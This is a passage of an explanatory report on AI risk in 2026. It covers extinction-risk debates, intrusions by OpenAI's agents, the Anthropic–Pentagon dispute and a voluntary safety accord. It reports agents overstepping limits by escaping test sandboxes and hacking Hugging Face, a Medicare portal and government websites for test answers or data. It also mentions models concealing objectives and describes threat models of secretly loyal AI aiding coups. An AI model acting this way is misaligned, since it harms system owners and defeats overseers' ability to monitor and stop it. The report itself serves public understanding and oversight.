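Many people distrust this reasoning, as they distrust Pascal's wager, because it lets anyone who invents a big enough disaster demand any sacrifice. The probability is also only a guess, and rewording the question can change it by a factor of two or much more. Drastic action might also increase the risk of extinction, for example by delaying a medical technology that would have stopped a pandemic, and nobody has a dependable estimate of that risk either.

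The reply is that ignoring an uncertain probability amounts to treating it as zero, which is also a guess and a less plausible one. Uncertainty can even raise the risk that people should plan for. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.4% or 10% should plan for the average, 5.2%. The critics are right that the higher guess accounts for nearly all of that average, so the evidence for it needs the closest scrutiny. But the claim that the risk is negligible needs the same scrutiny.

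Whether delaying AI is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the extinction risk. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths through better medicine, delaying it by a year would mean 6 million more deaths, or 0.07% of the world's 8.3 billion people. On this crude count, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. That reduction is less than a hundredth of the total risk if the total is 10%, but almost a fifth if the total is 0.4%, which would be a lot to achieve with one year's research.

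The calculation leaves out the future generations who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Including them would make the case for caution far stronger but also make the result depend even more on a guess.

### Are the warnings marketing?

The timing of Coxon's resignation fit the suspicion that warnings about extinction are a sales campaign. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was preparing its own public share sale. When a company warns that its product could end the world, the product sounds powerful and the company sounds responsible. The website The State of AI argued that talk of existential risk had served Anthropic for years as "product differentiation", with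 very little downside for the company.

The charge fits Coxon badly. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused it of acting irresponsibly and urged researchers at both companies to call for different conditions. Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic, so they had more to gain from its success. But saying that a company has no plan to control its future product would be a strange way to promote it, and some readers responded by calling for a boycott.

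Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling shares, on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the prospectus as warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%.

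Such a document is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. The law requires companies to disclose risks, and investors can sue over any they omit, so lawyers list everything they can think of. Even so, Anthropic's list is long. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts it at nearly 70,000 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. Much of Anthropic's list concerns ordinary matters such as keeping staff and complying with regulations.

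Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, although that is where a company would be expected to use extinction as a selling point. He thinks the document plays the danger down "quite a lot" so that Anthropic sounds like a normal company. However, the founders' letter to investors describes AI as so powerful that people can use it "for ill as well as good", and presents Anthropic as the company that exists to prevent the harm. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the charge that Anthropic uses the danger to sell itself. Anthropic does sell its caution, which gives it a reason to keep the danger in view, but only up to the point where it would frighten investors.

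Some of Anthropic's harshest critics think the warnings are sincere rather than a sales trick. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the companies could stop developing their most dangerous kind of agent with almost no effect on their expected revenue. He thinks they continue because of a quasi-religious belief that superintelligence will save or destroy the world. He thinks the staff are mistaken, though, because he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own.

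Financial motives also cannot explain the older estimates or Hinton's. In 2016, the median AI researcher surveyed put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. Anthropic did not exist then, and few researchers held shares in AI companies. Hinton had already left Google when he put the odds of a catastrophe at 10–20%.

### Are they a moral panic?

Coxon's message was not new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with that of Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 with a nearly identical complaint and drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and drew about a million views. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days. The argument for extinction had not strengthened enough since February to explain most of that difference.

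Lichtenberg suggests two explanations. The first is that by September most Americans opposed new data centres, partly because they expected higher electricity bills, and were ready to believe the worst of AI companies. The second is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. Lambert adds that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, and that a well-known forecaster of AI disaster appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. He sees this as opportunism rather than a conspiracy, because nobody involved knew how far the post would spread.

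A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so neither the number of views nor the panic is evidence of whether Coxon's claim is true. People also had new reasons for concern that summer, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that models had broken out of their testing environments. Those incidents were failures of control, which is relevant to Hubinger's estimate, but they did not come close to killing anyone.

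Panic harms the response to AI risk more than it weakens the case for taking the risk seriously. A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave the public anxious and "unsure what to do next". Lambert expects supporters of faster development to dismiss every AI risk as mass delusion, including the cyberattacks and biological threats that he takes seriously. Politicians reacted to Coxon within about 48 hours, when Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Leike had given much the same warning more than two years earlier, when governments would have had more time to act, but it drew a much weaker reaction.

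## The 2026 intrusions by OpenAI's agents

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Others used US government websites in unauthorised ways. The agents were working for OpenAI, not for customers, and nobody had told them to attack these targets. The intrusions became public out of order because OpenAI found most of them only when it reviewed its records after the attack on Hugging Face.

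### Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two of its most capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, could find and exploit security weaknesses. It had turned off safeguards that normally stop its models from doing this and ran the test in an isolated environment. The agents escaped to the internet and took answers to the test from Hugging Face's database. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he had never seen a language model act so autonomously in a cyber operation.

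OpenAI had missed a chance to stop the test. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff traced the activity to the agents, but those on call decided the test could continue. Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the later attack consisted of about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days.

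Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion with the help of open-source AI models, and was already investigating when the two companies made contact. OpenAI's security team had separately noticed unusual activity. Hugging Face announced the attack in mid-July without identifying who was behind it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and OpenAI said the following week that its own models were responsible. By 28 July, OpenAI had also found that the agents had entered four accounts on other services. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that day that the attack had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

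### Medicare

The Medicare intrusion happened a few weeks earlier. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the Australian government released in November after a senator asked for them. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. The published timeline contains no sign that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed at the time.

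OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email.

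The news therefore took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the intrusion, at least 29 more passed before it told anyone in Australia, and the last nine passed inside the Australian government. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, and it chose a poor way to deliver the warning. But Australia already had an AI safety institute, and nobody passed the warning to it for more than a week.

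Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion on 23 September. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he believed the agent had not accessed any personal information. OpenAI had told Services Australia the same, and described the non-public material as parts of the portal's internal program files and settings. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Albanese also criticised OpenAI's response. His government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the incident strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

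### American government websites

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken information from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and from the Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department. All of the information was public, but *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) reported that the agents had gained access in unauthorised ways. Both agencies said that no private data had been exposed.

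According to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), OpenAI found the SEC and Census activity in its own review. Transluce, an independent research lab, came across new details about activity that OpenAI had already identified, and passed them on. James Görgen's commentary *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) is only partly right that OpenAI missed these intrusions and Transluce found them.

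Transluce independently discovered an attempt to hack the Department of Education. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found that agents had made more than 200,000 requests to one of the department's websites on 17 June, including a rudimentary hacking attempt that failed. The agents were apparently trying to answer a question from a published test of web research, about which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of pupils reported as victims of racial harassment.

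Transluce told the department on 25 September, 100 days after the attempt. The department replied that its reviews had found no impact on its website or databases. That is good evidence that the agents did no damage, but it does not show that anyone in the department had noticed them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, noted that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might unintentionally intrude on government systems, which had already happened by then.

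Cable and colleagues also found agents using aggressive tactics on websites of the White House, the Departments of War and Justice, and several states. They did not find that an agent had reached non-public information in any of these cases. They were cautious about attributing the activity to OpenAI. More than 10,000 of the requests to the Department of Education carried a tag beginning with "oai", which points to the company. They were less confident that OpenAI was responsible for a series of failed attacks on Canada's national archives in May and June, when agents were apparently looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911.

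| Target | Date of activity | Who noticed | When the target learned | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Education (failed attempt) | 17 June | Transluce | 25 September, from Transluce | 25 September |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 11 September, from OpenAI | 23 September |
| Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face and OpenAI, separately | Noticed the attack itself | Mid-July; OpenAI named on 21 July |
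| SEC and Census Bureau | Summer | OpenAI's review, with details from Transluce | By late September, from OpenAI | 25 September |

### A further intrusion and the staff's warnings

In August OpenAI slowed some of its training and tightened its controls on testing and monitoring, according to Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* (2026). Görgen, citing MIT Technology Review, writes that the company admitted a new intrusion on 20 September. This incident is the least well documented, but if the account is right, the new controls failed within about a month.

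Görgen cites a New York Times report that staff warned OpenAI's management, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. Managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. In a letter to the company on 9 September, the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quoted an employee who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and asked for a full list of them.

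OpenAI has conceded part of this. In a July statement, it acknowledged that it needed stronger monitoring during internal tests and accepted that stricter controls would slow its research while it fixed the weaknesses. In September Altman said that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026). Neither statement addresses the charge that managers put the release schedule first. The alert of 27 June partly supports the employees' account, since the monitoring tool worked that time and people decided to carry on.

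Monitoring is also a very large task. At one minute per run, a person would need about 1,900 years to read a billion agent runs. A company working at this scale has to leave most of the checking to software, and a fault that appears once in a billion runs will still appear several times in several billion. Newer models may make the work harder. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers and outside experts had warned that the company's new model, Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

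### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI did not disclose another episode until outsiders published it. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a disused German wiki for software developers. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not told the public and promised rules for disclosing such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Six independent investigations then found that agents had used more than ten other websites for unauthorised communication. The activity resembled spam in some ways and was not hacking, according to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known*.

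OpenAI published the promised rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The reports did not include the Medicare intrusion, and Görgen accuses the company of concealment. OpenAI may instead have left it out to protect the portal, because Services Australia had confirmed the weakness only the day before and publicity might have led criminals there. Australian officials were worried that OpenAI would make an announcement before they were ready.

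The four weeks before the email are much harder to defend. Bacon (2026) reported in *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* that Altman said OpenAI was trying to balance transparency against the need to understand clearly what had happened. This is a reasonable argument for delaying a public statement but a poor one for delaying a private warning, since OpenAI could have kept the warning short and noted what was still uncertain. On the day Albanese announced the intrusion, Altman was at the United Nations, calling for fast and accurate reporting of AI failures. But OpenAI's framework is voluntary, and Görgen notes that no public authority receives reports under the accord that AI companies signed at the White House six days later.

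### Are these ordinary security failures?

Some technical writers think talk of rogue AI is misleading. Dubach distinguishes what the models did from what the surrounding systems allowed them to do, and argues that 17,600 actions "do not make a rogue AI". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has collected so many similar cases that he files them under "accidental cyberattacks". In one, the testing company Irregular had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model attacked that website, mistaking it for part of the exercise.

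Governments have made mistakes of this kind too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, told OpenAI on 3 August about an incident during one of its own routine evaluations. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also reported that their agents misbehaved, so the problem is not limited to one company. If these are ordinary failures, the remedies are familiar: isolating tests properly, acting on alerts and fixing vulnerable websites. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, recommend much the same, and Hugging Face's quick response is some evidence for their view.

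This explanation fits the Irregular case very well and the Hugging Face case fairly well, since OpenAI had told those models to look for weaknesses and had turned off their safeguards. It fits the Medicare and Department of Education cases less well, because those agents were doing ordinary research and nobody had asked them to hack anything. A website's poor security explains why an agent could break in, but not why it tried. OpenAI calls this "misaligned model activity", which is a fair label because the company chose the goal but did not intend the means the agents used. The Medicare intrusion did less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but it is more worrying as evidence of how agents behave.

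### Evidence about extinction and about governments

There is no sign that any of these agents aimed to hurt people. They were looking for test answers, medical spending figures and school statistics. To reach these unrelated goals, they sought access that nobody had given them, as MIRI's argument about instrumental convergence predicts. But breaking into a statistics portal is far from sacrificing humanity for a task, and Thorstad's objection that one does not imply the other still holds. The agents also lacked almost everything RAND's researchers thought an AI would need to kill everyone. They controlled no weapons or factories and depended entirely on computers that people ran.

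People could still stop the agents in the American cases. Hugging Face stopped those on its servers, and OpenAI deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it. Bacon reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican who co-chairs the AI caucus in the US Congress, called the cases "another example of a loss of human control", but in the strict sense they were not. OpenAI no longer knew what its agents were doing, which is a less serious problem. But people can only stop an agent if they know that something is wrong, and nobody knew for up to 54 days after the Medicare intrusion.

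No government was the first to notice any of the main incidents. That supports the claim that states need help, although these were mild cases, and a security agency might have spotted an agent that stole secrets or damaged a system. Outsiders also have limits. Transluce worked from the public records of two websites, so it would have missed any agent that left no trace there. It also could not read the agents' reasoning, so it could not tell what some of their requests were for. OpenAI may have records that would answer such questions. A government with the right laws could force the company to hand them over, but Transluce cannot.

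## What the United States government did in 2025 and 2026

The United States required AI companies to hand over some of their safety records for a little over a year, until January 2025. Over the next two years, the federal government punished a leading developer for refusing a military contract term. It also signed a safety accord with six companies, but the accord contains no penalties. No other country has as much power over AI, since most of the leading developers and most of the known computing power for AI are American.

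### A safety order that lasted 15 months

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. President Joe Biden had signed the order on 30 October 2023. It required any company training a model with more than 10 to the 26th power calculations, more than any known model had used at the time, to notify the government and share the results of its safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national security, so he did not need a vote in Congress to issue the order, and Trump did not need one to revoke it.

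Officials might not have learned of the intrusions by OpenAI's agents even under the order, because it required companies to report test results rather than accidents. The Commerce Department also had not finished its rule on regular reporting. But when the order ended, officials could no longer use it to require information that companies otherwise share only if they choose to.

In June 2026 Trump also replaced NSM-25, Biden's national security memorandum on AI. The White House complained in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) that Biden's memorandum had burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates". The next president could cancel Trump's directives just as quickly. This ease of reversal is partly a strength, since elections are supposed to change policy, and rules for a fast-moving technology need revision. But a company has little reason to build years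 of safety work around a requirement that may last only one presidency.

Biden had also obtained voluntary promises from AI companies. Revoking his executive order did not cancel them, but nobody could enforce them. The companies promised, among other things, to let both their own staff and outsiders attack new models to find weaknesses. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

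### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of their later conflict and sets out the facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic's terms already allowed the military to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. They prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks a target without a human decision.

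In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, AI could combine millions of records, each of which officials may lawfully hold, into a detailed picture of everyone's life.

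The department held that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had suggested at a December meeting that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A commander under attack could hardly wait for an answer, though Anthropic may have meant the suggestion as a concession.

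On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created in 2010 to protect military systems from sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats contradict each other, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

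Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave some six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity" with the company, including activity unrelated to defence. Agencies from the Treasury to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped using Claude within days. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said he thought "we are very close here".

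### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported that in March Lin suspended the sanctions challenged in her court. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the exclusion challenged there. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict. They later upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026).

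| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under a 2010 law | Exclusion from the department's supply chain under a 2018 law |
| Who might cause the harm, in the law's definition | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court's view of the government's motive | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
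| Result | Mostly unlawful | Lawful |

Lin found that Anthropic could not disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, contrary to what Michael had written. Once the military has a copy of the model, Anthropic cannot see how the military uses it, change it or shut it down, and the department tests each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are a "black box". Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which it based largely on the company's public criticism. Lin ruled that the department could not punish a company for criticizing it, though she stressed that it could choose any supplier it liked.

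The appeals court was more concerned with what Anthropic does to Claude before delivering it. Anthropic trains its models to refuse some tasks, and the majority noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. According to Lin, Amodei had assured the department before the sanctions that Anthropic did not object to that use.

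The majority's concern is reasonable, because a refusal in battle could lead to deaths even if nobody intended sabotage. But every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the risk of refusal alone does not explain why the department excluded only Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", which is also true of Claude's competitors. The department can answer that other suppliers had accepted its terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

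Lee, Ramsden and Baptista point out in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) that Lin's judgment left the designation under the 2018 law standing. Anthropic therefore defeated the sweeping sanctions but remained shut out of the department's own supply chain. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a defence bill before Congress in July would forbid the government from designating an American company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

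The courts are part of the state, but they could act only because Anthropic sued. Retired military officers, employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting the company. Anthropic said the sanctions could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so a smaller supplier might have given in.

### Could AI help a few people seize power?

Amodei's reasons were political as well as technical. In an essay of January 2026 he called for firm limits on how democracies use AI, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar had made a similar argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power, or will not give it up, have always needed many helpers, but soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials may leak the plan or stay at home.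 If AI systems could do the helpers' work, a handful of leaders could take or keep power without them.

Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that obey him even when he breaks the law. Someone could secretly train AI systems to be loyal to him, and if the army later adopted those systems and they helped build their successors, they could pass that loyalty on. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might resist. The report recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having independent experts check them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the best models.

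The two uses that Anthropic ruled out fit this argument, because mass surveillance would help a leader find opponents and autonomous weapons would reduce the need for soldiers willing to shoot. Still, nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, and today's AI could not run an army. The department asked only for lawful uses, so its demand is not evidence of a plot. But government lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful, sometimes in secret, and a leader who wanted to stay in power would pick lawyers who agreed with him.

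A coup in one country would be an existential catastrophe only if the regime came to dominate the world and nobody could ever remove it. Past dictators died, and their armies sometimes changed sides. Machines that kept obeying a regime would make permanent rule easier to imagine, but the regime would still have to defeat every rival state.

Hegseth gave the main reply to Anthropic when he wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Unlike a president, Amodei cannot be voted out. If a company could switch off an army's AI during a war, its executives would hold the kind of power feared by Davidson and his colleagues, who count company leaders among the possible plotters. Trump's June memorandum addresses this danger. According to the White House, it requires departments to ensure that no company or other entity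 can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify AI that troops depend on.

This reply is convincing about who should command the armed forces but less convincing about who should limit them. In a democracy, legislatures and courts set those limits, and Congress could restrict autonomous weapons and surveillance with a mandate that Anthropic lacks. But the main American policy on autonomous weapons is a directive that the department issues to itself, and the June memorandum instructed Hegseth to update it.

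A company's refusal is a weak substitute for a law. As long as another capable supplier agrees, the refusal changes who sells the AI more than what the military can do with it. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal did bring the argument into public view and produce a court record that anyone can read.

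### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court ruled against his company, Amodei signed an accord with Trump at the White House. Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed, as did Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page agreement with four layers of protection for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

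1. Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
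4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Each layer is meant to catch the others' mistakes. For example, when OpenAI's staff let the June test continue despite an alert, a separate team could have overruled them, and a board committee could have asked why the release schedule mattered so much. An outside auditor visiting once or twice a year would probably have arrived too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face, but might have noticed earlier that nobody was watching the tests properly.

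The first layer is weak because each company decides what counts as a danger and when to stop. The wording reported in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) commits companies to "robust" controls but does not define the term. The second layer depends on whether managers let the internal team delay a profitable release.

The outside audit is the most important layer for anyone who does not trust the companies, but it is also the vaguest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or have the auditor examine only the safest part of its work, and still keep its promise. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would profit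 from stricter requirements, but financial auditors face rules on these same points.

Board committees also have limits. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so directors who blocked one of his models would risk losing their seats. A committee can also do little if the auditors miss the problem, or if managers persuade them to soften their description of it.

No company faces a penalty for ignoring any part of the accord, and no public authority receives reports under it, as Görgen noted in his commentary on the intrusions. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but courts do not enforce it as they would a constitution. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had already promised them. Google, Meta,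 OpenAI and Anthropic had joined the 2023 commitments, which included testing by outsiders. The board committee and the outside examination of a company's controls as well as its models are more substantial additions.

The accord's supporters think it gives companies room to improve safety as well as capability. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, made this case to Rugaber and colleagues, but Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". OpenAI's conduct that week gave some support to both views. The day before the signing, it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though no law required it to. But it could also restart the rollout whenever it judged the model safe enough.

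The signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. In November Desai was still asking for minimum qualifications for auditors. The one concrete follow-up she described came from the private sector, where an American accountants' association and a company called AIUC had begun offering businesses a combined audit of their AI agents, with new tests every three months.

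### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, does have the power to demand answers from AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence, to Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models.

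This investigation might give the accord some force. The FTC has often treated broken public promises, such as false statements in privacy policies, as deception. If a company falsely announced that independent auditors checked its controls, the commission could take it to court. The accord's vague wording makes this harder, because a company that had hired almost any outside firm could say it had kept its promise.

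The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI as well as Anthropic, even though OpenAI's president, Brockman, is on good terms with the administration. The Straits Times reported that he and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The subpoena to OpenAI weakens any suspicion that the administration was using the FTC against Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute.

But consumer protection law is poorly suited to extinction risk. The FTC usually investigates after something has gone wrong, and it has to connect the conduct to consumers being harmed or deceived. It does not approve new models before release, and a model that a company uses only in its own research may have no consumers.

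### The administration's case for restraint

Trump promised on the day of the accord that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, which he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. His administration had set out its policy in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the plan built on a January 2025 order by Trump that steered federal policy towards private research. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the plan's call to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" and innovate faster than competitors.

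Evidence supports the economic argument. Spending on data centres has sped up growth and raised share prices, as Rugaber and colleagues noted. Early rules could slow useful products or lock in measures that do not work. But this argument is stronger against detailed technical rules than against requiring companies to report accidents, which would cost little and help regulators learn what to regulate.

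Competition with China is harder to dismiss. If the United States slowed down and China did not, China's government, which Americans trust even less than their own, might end up with the most capable systems. Trump says the race has a winner, a loser and no second place. He also said that the United States was "leading by a lot". If that is right, American companies could spend a few extra weeks testing each model without losing their lead. The argument would be much stronger if the two countries were level.

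The administration also fears that large companies will use safety rules to keep out small ones. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulations that would suit it. A hypothetical $2 million audit would take 0.004% of the income of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 20% of the income of a start-up that earns $10 million. Desai shares this concern and wants requirements that match the level of risk.

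Lawmakers could avoid most of this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models, which small companies cannot afford to train. Self-regulation has a similar problem, because the accord's signatories, some of the industry's richest companies, have agreed to write its safety standards together.

Public opinion had moved towards stricter control by then. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. Such polls weaken the claim that an elected government has no mandate to regulate AI, though they are not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

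### Bills in Congress and the fight over state laws

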